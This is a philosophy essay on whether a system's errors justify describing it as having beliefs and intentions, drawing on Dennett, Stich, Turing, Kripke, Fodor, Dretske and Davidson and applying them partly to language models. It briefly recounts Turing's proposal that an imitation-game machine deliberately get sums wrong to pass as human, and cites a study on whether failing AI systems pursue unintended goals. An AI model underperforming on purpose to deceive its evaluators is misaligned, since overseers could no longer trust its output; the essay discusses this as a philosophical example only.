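# Whether a System's Errors Can Justify Attributing Beliefs and Intentions to It

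## Describing a system by its beliefs, and why its errors matter

We explain what people do by saying what they believed, what they wanted and how they reasoned. Philosophers call beliefs, desires and intentions *intentional states*, meaning mental states that are about something. The belief that a quarter is worth 25 cents, for example, is about quarters. *Intentional description* means explaining or predicting what a system does by ascribing such states to it. We readily apply it to other adults and fairly freely to dogs, but we disagree about applying it to computers. One proposal for settling this disagreement is that we may describe a system as believing, wanting and reasoning only if its errors are ones an observer could imagine making.

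*Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011), an essay from the early 1980s reprinted in Stich's collected papers, uses an example of wrong change to show how we ordinarily think about errors. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives a customer two cents too little, the obvious explanation is that he is not yet very good at doing sums in his head, rather than that he values a quarter at 23 cents or is a cheat. If a change machine makes the same error, two pennies have probably stuck in the chute, and nobody thinks the machine is bad at mental arithmetic.

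The boy made a *mistake*, a wrong output caused by a false belief or faulty reasoning. The machine had a *malfunction*, a wrong output caused by a part failing to work as it should. Alan Turing drew a similar distinction for computers in 1950. It is less clear which word applies when a language model works out the change and comes up two cents short. That depends on whether the model has any beliefs or reasoning that could be wrong.

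### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Most of the vocabulary for this dispute comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he imagines playing against a chess computer and describes three strategies, which he calls stances, for predicting its next move.

In the *design stance*, you predict a chess computer's move by following the instructions in its program, assuming every part works as designed. You can do this at the level of transistors, multipliers, or whole modules that generate strategies. In the *physical stance*, you ignore what the parts are for and predict from the machine's actual state and the laws of nature. This would succeed in principle, but for a chess computer it would take an absurd amount of work. We mostly use it for simple breakdowns, such as predicting that nothing will happen when you type because the machine isn't plugged in.

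A person playing against a chess computer uses the *intentional stance*. They assume that the machine is working and well designed, and ask what the best move would be, given the goals of chess, the rules, and the information the machine has, including any misinformation. Dennett considers it a small step to call that information "beliefs" and those goals "desires". In this early paper he doesn't care whether the computer *really* has beliefs. Calling them "belief-analogues" would lead to the same predictions. The same person can change stance with their job, taking the intentional stance as the opponent, the design stance as the redesigner and the physical stance as the repairman.

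Errors matter because the design and intentional stances both depend on assumptions that an error can violate. In the design stance, we assume that nothing malfunctions, and Dennett holds that we can predict a malfunction only from the physical stance. In the intentional stance, we also assume that the system is well designed, so a weakness in the program will make our predictions fail even when every transistor works.

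When a person does something we did not predict, we first revise the information we ascribed to him (perhaps he didn't hear, or doesn't know English) or the weight we gave to his goals, and doubt his rationality only after that. In extreme cases we abandon the intentional stance and manage the person from something like the design stance. Dennett's example is an asylum attendant handling a patient who obsessively does the opposite of what anyone suggests. We can also abandon the intentional stance gradually. Suppose a creature infers "B" from "if A then B" and "A" on some topics but not on others. We can replace the general rule with a separate rule for each topic where the creature makes the inference. Each added rule makes prediction more cumbersome, and eventually we are just describing the creature's design.

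Dennett rejects building a permitted level of error into a theory of belief. He compares it to adding a rule to chess under which a game with up to *k* illegal moves is still legal. Poor players may make three illegal moves a game without anyone noticing, but that does not mean they are playing a different game in which three are allowed. He concludes that there is no coherent intentional description of a person who sincerely avows a contradiction.

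Stich thinks this is false of ordinary belief-talk, and his evidence is the lemonade stand. "He added it up wrong" and "he miscalculated his bank balance" are already intentional explanations. We can make sense of the two missing cents without looking inside the boy's head or treating him as a broken device. Stich is surely right about the everyday notion of belief. But he needs to say which errors we can explain this way and which force us to a lower level of explanation, because cases like Dennett's asylum example are real too.

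The three stances may also leave things out. *Making the "stance" explicit*, a post on an AI discussion forum, gives the example of the shapes that large flocks of birds make in the air, which none of the stances predicts well. Its author also reports finding it very useful to treat base models (language models before the extra training that turns them into assistants) as having beliefs, but of little use to treat them as having goals. If that is right, a system might qualify as having beliefs but not desires, and an error could count against attributing desires to it without counting against attributing beliefs.

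### What would make the description true

Describing a system as having beliefs can be useful even if the description isn't true, and philosophers disagree about what else is needed to make it true. For an *interpretivist*, a system believes something if attributing that belief to it is part of the best way to predict and make sense of its behaviour. A *representationalist* requires an internal state with the right content and the right causal role. For example, if you believe the milk is in the fridge, you have a state that represents the milk as being there and combines with thirst to send you to the kitchen.

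Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the best-known version of interpretivism, although he also claims to be a kind of realist. He argues that to really believe something is just to be a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief. One objection is that this would make everything a believer. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett excludes the lectern because we could already predict this without ascribing beliefs to it, whereas ascribing beliefs to people and chess computers lets us predict much more than we otherwise could. He treats whether the brain also contains inner states that match the beliefs we ascribe as a separate empirical question. He expects some version of that idea to prove correct, but denies that it must.

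An interpretivist can attribute false beliefs to someone, but needs to explain how they arose. For example, someone wrongly believes there is a snake on the barstool because he correctly believes that he seems to see one and that he is sitting a yard from the stool. Dennett tells of a man in a bar who phoned a biologist to settle a bet, asked whether rabbits are birds, and swore when told they are not. Perhaps he really believed they were, but we would want to hear more before accepting that.

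The two views disagree about errors that nobody can make sense of. A firm representationalist says that the person had a definite belief that our methods failed to find. Dennett says that in such cases there is no fact of the matter about exactly what the person believed.

Both views have been applied to language models. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians? (2024)* takes an interpretivist approach. It argues that when a model produces a name that refers to something new, beliefs, desires and intentions explain this more easily than implementation details do. It concludes that anyone who gives interpretivism some credence should become somewhat more confident that the models have such states. Goldstein and Levinstein take a representationalist approach. They look for mental representations and dispositions to act, but focus mostly on the representations.

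Finding representations in a system would not be enough to show that it has beliefs. *Are language models rational? (2024)* grants, for the sake of argument, that models represent the world, but argues that beliefs are a special kind of representation with their own standard of correctness. If you aren't the head chef at a French restaurant, you make no mistake by imagining that you are, but you do make one by believing it. Beliefs differ from imaginings partly because they can be mistaken in this way, which is one reason to expect a system's errors to matter when deciding whether it has beliefs.

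However, a wrong answer alone does not show that a system lacks an ability. *Critique of some recent philosophy of LLMs minds* disputes the inference that a mind which makes mistakes in some type of reasoning cannot have that capacity implemented inside it. People make mistakes in every type of reasoning they have, especially when drunk or sleepy. A single failure may mean that the ability was absent or that something interfered with it.

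### Why right answers are weak evidence

A schoolchild can work out 17 × 24 on paper, a pocket calculator can compute it with a circuit, and a lookup table can retrieve it from a stored list of problems and answers. All three give 408. Any system that is good at the task should give the correct answer, so a correct answer hardly helps you tell which kind of system you have.

A wrong answer can be more useful. Suppose the answer is 388. That is what you get if you multiply 17 by 4, write down the 8 from 28, forget to carry the 2, and do everything else properly (48 + 340). Evidence favours one hypothesis over another by the ratio of the probabilities that each gives it, so we can put some invented but not crazy numbers on this. Say the child gets such sums right 95% of the time, and that one error in five is this particular dropped carry. Say 1% of the table's entries are corrupt, and that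 a corrupt entry is equally likely to be any of the other 899 three-digit numbers. Then:

- For the answer 408, the ratio of child to table is 0.95 / 0.99, or about 0.96. You have learned next to nothing.
- For the answer 388, it is (0.05 × 0.2) / (0.01 / 899), or about 900 in favour of the child.

The size of that second number depends entirely on the assumption that corruption is random. An answer of 388 also would not distinguish the child from a calculator whose carrying circuit had failed at that one step, because the calculator would print the same answer. But the example does show that errors can provide information that correct answers don't, provided the rival hypotheses predict different errors.

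The same worry applies to tasks much more complex than multiplication. In a 1985 conference paper on whether machines can understand, Sloman warned that human-like performance on any finite set of tests does not guarantee convincing behaviour in other situations. He thought it risky to adopt the intentional stance on the basis of behaviour alone, and wanted to examine the system's design as well. Dennett does not count mere storage as belief. A man who owns an encyclopedia in a language he cannot read has the information in some sense, but not in the sense a chess player needs.

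Stich retells a thought experiment of Dennett's in which two robots, Ruth and Sally, behave like a woman named Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely model Mary's. Sally's program has the same inputs and outputs as Ruth's but computes the outputs differently, so Sally's delays and errors may not match Mary's. This is slightly odd, since wrong answers are also outputs. The account is consistent only if we describe the outputs coarsely, as everyday actions, and leave out the slips. Dennett accepts this because Mary's beliefs and desires predict Sally's actions as well as they predict Ruth's. Someone who thinks errors bear on belief will object that he has discarded the data that could distinguish the robots.

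### The imaginability criterion and its versions

Under the proposed *imaginability criterion*, an observer may describe a system as believing, wanting and reasoning only if that observer could imagine making the errors the system makes.

The claim above does not seem to have a canonical published statement, and its wording is combined from similar claims. The closest is a remark Stich makes while explaining where Dennett went wrong. He says Dennett was thinking about unfamiliar failings. When someone makes "a mistake we can't readily imagine ourselves ever making", we do start to look for strange beliefs or hidden desires, and if bizarre mistakes pile up we grow reluctant to ascribe beliefs at all. Stich gives the example of Otto, who is supposed to order an evacuation when a red light flashes. The light flashes and Otto does nothing. He says that he had memorised the plan, saw the light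 and was paying attention, but that it just never occurred to him to give the order. Nobody would accept that as an excuse. Stich thinks the irrationality that threatens the use of "belief" and "desire" is the kind we cannot imagine in ourselves.

Stich was describing what people do, not proposing a rule. Weber (1921) had earlier made a related point in *Methodological Foundations of Sociology*, where he included the confusions to which we are liable ourselves among the things we can understand in other people. Philosophers of translation have a similar idea, the principle of humanity, which holds that an interpreter should ascribe the thoughts she would expect of someone like herself.

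The exact wording still leaves unclear how the criterion applies to systems that make no errors. If it requires only that any errors that occur be imaginable, a flawless lookup table passes automatically, and so does the lectern. If it requires that some imaginable errors have occurred, a flawless reasoner fails because it has made none. The first reading is weaker and more sensible, but under it, passing the test means little until the system has made a few errors.

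People who find the criterion attractive may also mean different things by it. They may think imaginable errors are necessary for intentional description, sufficient for it, or only some evidence for it. Each of these claims can be about a single wrong output or the system as a whole.

| | One episode | The whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | This output is a mistake only if the observer could imagine making it | The system has beliefs only if the observer could imagine making its errors |
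| Sufficient | If the observer could imagine making this error, it is a mistake | If the observer could imagine making its errors, the system has beliefs |
| Evidence | An imaginable error makes it more likely that this output is a mistake | A record of imaginable errors makes it more likely that the system has beliefs |

One good counterexample would refute any of the claims in the top two rows. The calculator with the failed carry already seems to count against "sufficient" in the single-episode column. The claims in the bottom row are much harder to refute, but defending them requires empirical evidence about how often believers and non-believers make each kind of error.

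Bennett argues in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that we are justified in attributing beliefs and intentions to an animal when doing so unifies the facts across many episodes and lets us predict things like "it will go after that rabbit somehow". Any one of those episodes could have another explanation. If he is right, a single error, whether strange or humanlike, should not decide whether we attribute beliefs to a system.

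When people say that errors *ground* the attribution of beliefs, they could mean three things. Errors could be part of what it is to have a belief, evidence that a system has one, or what entitles an observer to say that it has one. Similarly, a body temperature of 39°C constitutes a fever, is evidence of an infection, and entitles a school nurse to send a child home.

The constitutive claim is the strongest, and it fits poorly with both theories of belief. For a representationalist, a belief is a state inside the system, so its existence doesn't depend on what an observer can imagine. Dennett, an interpretivist, ascribes beliefs to creatures on a distant planet that share none of our foibles, as long as natural selection has made their behaviour suit their needs. In his 1981 essay he also calls it intolerable that a thing should be a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one.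 A criterion based on what an observer could imagine invites that result, because observers differ in imagination.

If the criterion concerns only when an observer is justified in attributing beliefs, it is compatible with that justification varying between observers. An experienced teacher may be justified in saying "he forgot to carry" where a novice sees only a wrong number, even if nothing about the pupil differs. But on this reading, losing the justification for attributing beliefs no longer shows that the beliefs are absent.

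As a claim about evidence, the criterion competes with the approach in *The Hot Mess of AI*, where Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split the errors of reasoning models (language models trained to write out a long chain of steps before answering) into a systematic part and a random part. They want to know whether AI systems that fail will be pursuing goals nobody intended or just acting nonsensically. The split depends on whether the errors share a direction, and errors can do that even if no human could imagine making any of them.

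## Mistakes and malfunctions

To use errors as evidence of whether a system has beliefs, we need to be able to recognise a mistake before we have decided whether the system believes anything. The examples of the lemonade boy and the change machine don't test whether we can do this, because we already knew what each of them was.

In 1950, Turing argued that people who said machines can never make mistakes were confusing two kinds of error. An *error of functioning* is a mechanical or electrical fault that makes a machine behave differently from how its designers intended. An *error of conclusion* is a false output, which is possible only once somebody attaches a meaning to the machine's output signals. The abstract machines that philosophers like to discuss are mathematical objects with no parts to break, so they cannot make errors of functioning. But Turing saw no reason why a machine could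 not make errors of conclusion. It might type "0 = 1" repeatedly, or it might generalise from limited observations, and any method for doing that will sometimes give a false result.

The distinction between errors of functioning and errors of conclusion only partly matches the one between malfunctions and mistakes. Errors of functioning are malfunctions, but errors of conclusion include far more than mistakes. A machine that types "0 = 1" all day makes an error of conclusion with every line, yet it presumably believes nothing. One output can also be both kinds of error, as when a calculator prints the wrong answer 388 because its carrying circuit has failed.

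In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person through typed questions. The machine could give itself away by being too good at arithmetic, so Turing proposes that it deliberately get some sums wrong. Anyone could imagine making these errors, but they are not malfunctions, because the program is working, and they are not mistakes, because they don't come from a false belief or bad reasoning. The printed answer alone doesn't show whether a wrong sum is a malfunction, a mistake or deliberate.

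### What a mistake has to fit into

In sections 71 to 75 of *On Certainty*, a collection of his late notes, Wittgenstein imagines a friend who one day thinks he has been living for a long time in some place where he has never lived. Wittgenstein would call this a mental disturbance, perhaps a passing one, rather than a mistake. He then asks whether we can say that a mistake has a *ground* as well as a cause, meaning roughly that it fits into what the person knows correctly.

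Suppose a colleague turns up on Tuesday for a Wednesday meeting. He knew the meeting was on the 14th but looked up the date on last year's calendar. Everything he did makes sense except his choice of calendar. A delusion also has a cause, such as a fever, but nothing else the person knows leads to it.

Wittgenstein asks whether a mistake is an error that fits into what a person otherwise knows, but he does not offer this as a definition. He also wonders whether the difference lies in the error itself or in how an observer treats it. If we use this as a test, we need a fairly long list of other things the person knows. We have such a list for people, but not for a machine whose beliefs are in doubt.

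Section 143 of the *Philosophical Investigations* raises a problem for sorting errors by their pattern first and bringing in beliefs later. Wittgenstein warns that there is no sharp line between a random mistake and a systematic one. He describes a pupil who is learning to write the numerals in order. If the pupil writes them at random, communication stops. If he only goes wrong now and then, this differs from the first case in frequency. If he writes 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, we are almost tempted to say that he has misunderstood us.

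Suppose a pupil writes 1, 0, 3, 2, 4, 5, 7, 6, 9, 8. If he is trying to count normally, he has four pairs wrong and one right. If he is following a rule of swapping neighbours, "4, 5" is his only error. We cannot say which digits are errors until we say which rule he is following.

### Malfunctioning relative to a program

Saul Kripke made a general argument on this point, first in his 1982 book on Wittgenstein and then in a 1984 lecture, which Burgess (2016) sets out from a transcript in *Kripke on Functionalism*. In the lecture, Kripke argues against functionalism, which in its simplest form treats mental states as states of a program the brain runs.

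Burgess illustrates the argument with "nultiplication", a function that gives the ordinary product for numbers below some limit *N* and zero otherwise. He makes *N* larger than the number of particles in the visible universe, so no calculator will ever receive an input on which multiplication and nultiplication differ. This raises the question of what makes a calculator a multiplier rather than a nultiplier.

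Kripke argues that we cannot show that a machine multiplies by saying it would give the true product for any input if it never broke down, because "breaking down" assumes what we wanted to establish. An object malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, and no physical property of the object corresponds to "supposed to". At most, we can learn from physics whether the object malfunctions *if we consider it as running a particular program*, but not which program to consider.

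The calculator that prints 388 instead of 408 is faulty if it is meant to multiply, but it works correctly if it is meant to multiply without that one carry. By the second standard, a technician who made it print 408 would be introducing a fault. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, makes the same point about a machine that has always added correctly and then outputs 5 for some large sum. We want to say it malfunctioned, but that assumes it was running a program for addition.

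Replacing the machine's past outputs with its *dispositions*, meaning what it would output for each possible input, does not help much. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains why with a speaker who answers 10 to "6 + 5", 11 to "6 + 6" and 12 to "6 + 7". If she means whatever function her answers follow, then she means "one less than the sum" and all three answers are right. This account of meaning therefore cannot count a consistent error as an error, even though we would like to say that she means *plus* and keeps getting it wrong.

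Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View*, extends Kripke's argument from minds to physical computers and denies that the difficulty of identifying a malfunction comes from a lack of evidence. Opening the machine may reveal a gear with a missing tooth, but we still need to know whether the gear was meant to have that tooth.

In practice, we ask the manufacturer what counts as a malfunction. Kripke accepts that this works for ordinary machines, which have designers. Baker (2009) goes further in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, arguing that the norms by which artefacts malfunction are part of reality, not only of our concepts. Both views allow us to distinguish the change machine's malfunctions from its normal operation. The distinction depends on the intentions of the engineers who built the machine, so we don't need to attribute any to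 the machine itself. The distinction is less clear when several people have a claim to decide what a computer is for, and Buechner leaves open which user decides. It is less clear still for a language model, because its developers choose what to train it on and what to reward but don't write the procedure it uses to produce answers.

Brains have no manufacturer to give their parts a purpose, but many philosophers would say that natural selection does, so hearts are *for* pumping blood because pumping blood is why they spread. Burgess disagrees, saying that a Darwinian can tell us what hearts do but not what they are for. According to *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* (2021), Dennett thinks we use the intentional stance to read purposes into both human and natural design, which always leaves some room for interpretation. If Dennett is right, calling something a malfunction also involves interpreting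 its purpose.

Kripke's argument applies to people as much as to computers, and we still distinguish slips of the tongue from strokes despite it. So it can't show that machines in particular lack beliefs. But it does show that we can't identify a system's malfunctions from its outputs and physical make-up without assuming something about what the system is supposed to do.

### The horse and the cow

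Philosophers who wanted to explain beliefs in purely physical terms faced the same problem. Their simplest idea was that an inner state means whatever reliably causes it. If a state in your head reliably occurs when a horse is in front of you, it means *horse*.

Suppose you also mistake cows for horses on dark nights, as in Jerry Fodor's well-known example, and call the inner state S. In one imagined week, you meet 100 horses, and S switches on every time. You also meet 45 cows. S stays off for the 40 you meet in daylight but switches on for the 5 you meet in the dark.

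Cows in the dark cause S as reliably as horses do. By the theory's rule, S therefore means *horse or cow in the dark*, and you made no mistakes, although we want to say that S means *horse* and that you made five. This is the *disjunction problem*. Whenever something unexpected triggers the state, we can add it to the meaning with an "or", and the error disappears. Other meanings would give different numbers of mistakes for the same week.

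| What S means | S on when it should be off | S off when it should be on |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 5 | 0 |
| Horse, or cow in the dark | 0 | 0 |
| Horse or cow | 0 | 40 |

The rows do not differ in any physical fact. A reader who always chooses the row with the fewest errors will pick the second, and so will never find that anyone misrepresents anything.

Fred Dretske tried to explain error by appealing to functions. Feser (2010) illustrates the idea with a doorbell. When crossed wires make the bell ring, we still take the ring to mean that somebody pressed the button, because the bell's function is to indicate button-presses. We give the bell that function, so Dretske looked for natural functions that come from biological need. His example is a marine bacterium with internal magnets. In the northern hemisphere, these steer it down, away from the oxygen-rich surface water that would kill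 it. A bar magnet held nearby can steer it up into that water.

The bacterium has misrepresented something if its magnets have the function of indicating where the oxygen-free water is. If their function is only to indicate the direction of the magnetic field, they did so perfectly and the bacterium was unlucky. Dretske himself saw the difficulty, which is that natural selection favoured the magnets under both descriptions, since the field points towards oxygen-free water in the bacterium's usual home.

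Dretske suggested that a learning period could fix what a mental state means. A teacher shows you horses in good light until a state S tracks them, and later responses to cows then count as false. Fodor replied that a cow in the dark would have triggered S during the lessons too, if you had seen one. He proposed instead that S means *horse* because of an *asymmetric dependence*, in which cows trigger S only because horses do. If horses stopped triggering S, cows would stop too, whereas better night vision would stop cows from triggering S but not horses.

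Critics have a fairly direct reply to this clever proposal. Cows in the dark and horses both trigger S by way of a horsey appearance. If that appearance no longer triggered S, neither would the cows or the horses. So perhaps S means *horsey appearance*, in which case applying S to a cow in the dark is not an error. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that neither Dretske's proposal nor Fodor's achieves what its author hoped, and in particular that Dretske's appeal to learning does not secure the possibility of misrepresentation. The blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* reports a conversation in which three philosophers with ties to Rutgers said it was accepted wisdom that nobody had properly solved the disjunction problem. The post itself is more hopeful and says the theories made important progress.

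The outcome of this debate matters less to the question about errors than one might expect. If a theory of this type succeeds in explaining what a state means by its function or causal links, we will then use that meaning to work out which occurrences of the state are errors. Nobody in the debate proposes to find the errors first and derive the meaning from them.

### Davidson on being surprised

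Donald Davidson connected belief and error more closely than anyone above. In *Thought and Talk* (1975), he claimed that having a belief requires understanding that one could be mistaken, and therefore having the concept of belief. *Rational Animals* (1982) supports this with an argument about surprise. You believe there is a coin in your pocket, but you empty it and find none. Surprise, in Davidson's sense, requires noticing that what you believed a moment ago differs from how things are; being startled is not enough. He thought that having beliefs requires the capacity for such surprise and that this capacity requires language, so he concluded that dogs have no beliefs.

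Davidson's standard for belief is very demanding. Three-year-olds usually fail tests in which they must predict where someone with a false belief will look for a toy, yet few people conclude that three-year-olds have no beliefs about where their own toys are. Davidson could answer that these children have something less than full belief, but then this lesser state would explain most of what we ordinarily explain by belief.

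A more modest idea seems worth keeping, which is to look at what a system does after it makes an error. A pupil who calculates 17 × 24 as 388, checks by adding 17 twenty-four times, and then looks for the carry she missed is treating her answer as something that could be false. Such behaviour wouldn't be conclusive either, because nobody attributes beliefs to computer memory that corrects its own errors. This memory stores extra check digits, which it uses to detect when a stray particle has flipped a bit and to flip it back.

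Even if Davidson is right that a creature must have the concept of error to have beliefs, his claim does not help someone who wants to separate mistakes from malfunctions before deciding whether a system has beliefs. It does not require the creature to make any particular errors. A believer who understood that she might be wrong, but never was, would still meet his requirement.

### The circularity argument

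These cases all point to the same objection to grounding attributions of belief in errors. Laid out in steps, it goes like this:

1. To justify attributing beliefs to a system by its errors, we must first sort those errors into mistakes and malfunctions.
2. A mistake is a wrong output that comes from a false belief or faulty reasoning.
3. So to classify an output as a mistake, we must say what the system took to be so, or what it was trying to work out.
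4. To say this is already to attribute intentional states to the system.
5. Therefore the sorting presupposes the attribution that it was meant to justify.

Premise 2 is a definition, and steps 3 and 4 follow from it fairly directly. If anything is wrong here, it is premise 1.

A defender of the imaginability criterion can say that she never sorts errors by the system's beliefs, because she asks only whether she herself could imagine making the error. This is a fair point, but she still has to decide what to imagine. In the place of the change machine, she could imagine working out the change from a quarter or letting coins fall down a chute, and only the first is something she could get wrong by bad arithmetic. She can avoid circularity by asking whether she could have made the error if the machine were trying to give change, since supposing that it has this aim does not attribute the aim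 to it. But a yes would show only that the error is compatible with the machine's having beliefs, and she would need something further to conclude that it has them.

### Marking against a standard of our own

We can also resist premise 1 by dropping the word "mistake" and marking the answers ourselves. A teacher with a task and an answer key can mark 388 wrong without knowing whether a child, a calculator or a lookup table produced it. This is again an error of conclusion in Turing's sense, since the teacher supplies the meaning.

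We can count a system's errors, see which questions produce them, and look for patterns, such as the subtraction errors that children make repeatedly. None of this requires any view about what is going on inside the system.

An output can be wrong without being a mistake. A jammed change machine gives wrong outputs, and so does a machine that deliberately gives wrong sums in the imitation game. A father who lets his daughter win at draughts plays moves that are bad by the standard of the game but good by his own. Similarly, if a language model trained only to predict text is given a page of a child's botched sums to continue, a wrong answer could well be the best prediction of what comes next. We would mark that answer wrong, although the model has done exactly what its training rewarded. We can therefore identify errors before attributing any beliefs, but we can't determine which of them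 are mistakes in the same way.

### Adjusting both together

The alternative is to accept the circularity and deny that it is harmful, as Dennett does in *Intentional Systems*. What we say a creature believes depends on what we say it wants, and vice versa, and he writes that this circularity "is no accident". Three things constrain which beliefs and wants we can attribute to the creature: what it demonstrably needs to survive, the regularities in its behaviour, and the assumption that evolution has designed it well. Only the regularities apply to a language model without further argument.

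Davidson illustrates the procedure in a 1974 essay. Ketches and yawls are sailing boats that look much alike but differ in where the smaller mast stands. A ketch sails past and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Perhaps he misjudged the position of the mast, or perhaps he saw it correctly and uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch. His remark alone doesn't settle which. You choose the combination of belief and meaning that best fits everything else he says and does, and you revise it if he surprises you later.

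The same procedure works on the speaker who answers 10 to "6 + 5". One hypothesis is that she means *plus* but counts up wrongly, starting from the 6 itself ("six, seven, eight, nine, ten"). Another is that "plus" is her word for one less than the sum. More sums of this kind will never distinguish the two, because both predict the same answers. A better test is to have her push together a pile of six marbles and a pile of five, then count them. If she means *plus*, she should get eleven, look puzzled and recheck her working. If she means one less than the sum, counting eleven marbles gives her no reason to change her answer. A Kripkean sceptic will reply that she may mean something odd by "count" as well. No finite number of such tests can rule that out, but the result is still informative to anyone who doesn't share the sceptic's doubt.

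A further test can also show whether a machine's error is a mistake or a malfunction, without anyone having to decide in advance. Say a drinks machine charges 12 cents, takes a quarter, and returns 11 cents instead of 13. It may be counting the quarter as 23 cents, or two pennies may have stuck on their way out. If someone then buys a drink with two quarters, the machine owes 38 cents. It will return 34 if it counts each quarter as 23 cents, and 36 if two pennies stick again.

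The test does not establish whether the machine has beliefs at all. If it returns 34 cents, we can conclude that it contains a wrong value for quarters, but not that it *believes* anything about them. Most people would say that a technician had entered the wrong number. Mutual adjustment works well for choosing which belief to attribute once we are attributing beliefs. Whether to attribute any, which is what Dennett asked about the lectern, depends on far more than the errors.

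### Which sense of "ground" survives

The idea that errors could be part of what it is to have a belief faces a serious problem. An output is a mistake only because of the belief or reasoning behind it, so the mistake can't also be what makes that belief exist. Davidson does make a claim about what it is to have a belief, but he says it depends on understanding error, and a record of errors is no substitute for that understanding.

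Errors can help justify attributing beliefs, but only in combination with other knowledge. Someone who explains a colleague's mistaken arrival on Tuesday by saying "he looked at last year's calendar" is justified because she already knows a good deal about him. Without that knowledge, his arrival would justify very little.

The circularity argument barely affects the evidential sense. When we compared a child with a corrupted lookup table as sources of the answer 388, we did not first have to label the answer a mistake. The dropped carry was part of the hypothesis that a child produced the answer, and the only data were the digits on the page. Evidence of this type therefore does not presuppose its conclusion. But at least one of the rival hypotheses must imply that the system has no beliefs.

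## The case for requiring errors an observer could imagine making

Errors could be useful evidence about beliefs without *imaginable* errors being special in any way. To show that they are special, a defender of the imaginability criterion could argue as follows:

1. When we describe a system by its beliefs and aims, we explain what it does by reasons that we can find intelligible.
2. An error is intelligible in this way only if we can see how someone with certain beliefs and aims would come to make it.
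3. To see this, we have to imagine making the error ourselves.
4. So we may give an intentional description only of errors that we can imagine making.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but no single philosopher seems to defend all of them. Support for premises 1 and 2 comes mostly from work in the 1970s on how to interpret a speaker whose language we don't know. Support for premise 3 comes from later work on how people understand each other. The argument covers only single errors, so reaching a conclusion about a whole system takes another step. The lemonade boy example will show how hard that step is.

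### Reasons we can follow

Stich describes an astronaut who sets his controls wrongly and sends his craft into a spin. Perhaps the on-board computer was down and he made a mistake while calculating the setting by hand. Or perhaps he could see a nearby asteroid through the window, knew that its gravity was pulling on the craft, and forgot to allow for it. Both explanations include what he was trying to do and what he believed, so we can understand how he arrived at the wrong setting. If a short circuit had moved the lever, we could explain the spin just as well without mentioning anything the astronaut thought.

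Davidson tried to say why explanations of the first kind must make sense to the person giving them. Suppose you hear a stranger utter the same sentence whenever it rains. As with the remark about the yawl, you have to work out his meaning and his beliefs together. Under Davidson's *principle of charity*, you assume that the stranger is mostly right, by your own standards, about what is going on around him, and conclude that he is probably talking about rain. If you allowed that he might be wrong about anything at any time, you couldn't rule out any meaning for his sentence.

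Davidson thought that a false belief needs a background of true ones to be about anything. In *Thought and Talk*, he asks how sure we are that some ancient people believed the earth was flat. If they believed almost none of the things we believe about the earth, it becomes unclear whether their belief was about the earth.

People use the word "charity" for several requirements. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore list four principles that they find in Dennett's work. An interpreter must represent a creature's beliefs as mostly true and mostly coherent. She must also represent the creature as believing everything that follows from its beliefs (the *closure* principle), and as mostly wanting what would be good for it.

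Nobody satisfies the closure principle, and Dennett treats it as an idealisation. Stich's example is Oscar, a safety engineer who fails to stop an operation that ends in an explosion. The data on his desk implied an equation that any competent engineer would recognise as a sign of danger, but the implication depended on a theorem that a Cambridge professor proved only six months later. We don't say that Oscar believed the equation, nor are we puzzled that he didn't. The principle about wanting what is good for you has similar exceptions. Another of Stich's characters knows that one taste of chocolate will give him a week of painful hives, but after staring at a chocolate bar for a minute, he buys it and eats it. His behaviour is irrational, but most readers will easily understand it.

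### The man with the martini

A rule that only requires attributed beliefs to be mostly true doesn't specify which false beliefs we should be willing to attribute. Richard Grandy addressed this in *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973). In his example, Paul has just arrived at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man in front of him is not a philosopher and is drinking water from a martini glass. The only person at the party drinking a martini is a philosopher, but he is out in the garden, where Paul can't see him.

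An interpreter who follows simple charity, and so wants Paul's beliefs to be true, should say that he is talking about the man in the garden. This is absurd, because Paul has no idea that the man exists. It is much more sensible to attribute to Paul a false belief about the man in front of him, since anyone would take water in a martini glass for a martini. Grandy's *principle of humanity* tells an interpreter to make the connections between a person's beliefs, desires and surroundings as similar to her own as possible. An interpreter who follows it can therefore attribute a false belief that we can understand, where simple charity would require a true one that Paul could have reached only by luck.

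In *Three Varieties of Knowledge* (1991), Davidson asks the interpreter to assume that a speaker is responding to the same features of the world that she would respond to in similar circumstances. He never held the crude version of charity that only counts true beliefs. If the interpreter stood where Paul is standing, she would respond to the man in front of her. Davidson's version of charity and the principle of humanity therefore give the same result about the party, and both require the interpreter to think about how things look from Paul's position.

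The principle of humanity supports premise 2 more directly than the principle of charity does. A charitable interpreter tolerates errors as long as there aren't too many, whereas a humane one asks how each error came about. She can therefore accept that a creature is usually wrong about some subject. Stich mentions an animal that falls ill after one meal and then treats every similar food as poisonous. Nearly all its beliefs about what is poisonous could be false, but it will do very well if it has plenty of other things to eat. An interpreter can see the sense in that policy, and has probably avoided a food herself after it made her ill.

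### Objections to the first two premises

Beliefs might exist whether or not anybody can make sense of them, in which case premise 1 would be about the interpreter's limits rather than the system's. Fodor and Lepore press a version of this objection against Dennett. Suppose a creature's beliefs are, by definition, mostly true. A creature could still have "shmeliefs", which play the same role in its behaviour and are about the same things but don't have to be mostly true. Similarly, we could insist that nothing counts as a belief unless we find it intelligible, but that would only settle how we use the word. A creature that baffled us might still be thinking perfectly well about the world in shmeliefs.

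A defender can fall back on the weaker reading, on which the criterion specifies only when an observer is entitled to attribute beliefs. She must then accept that a creature whose errors baffle us may still have beliefs.

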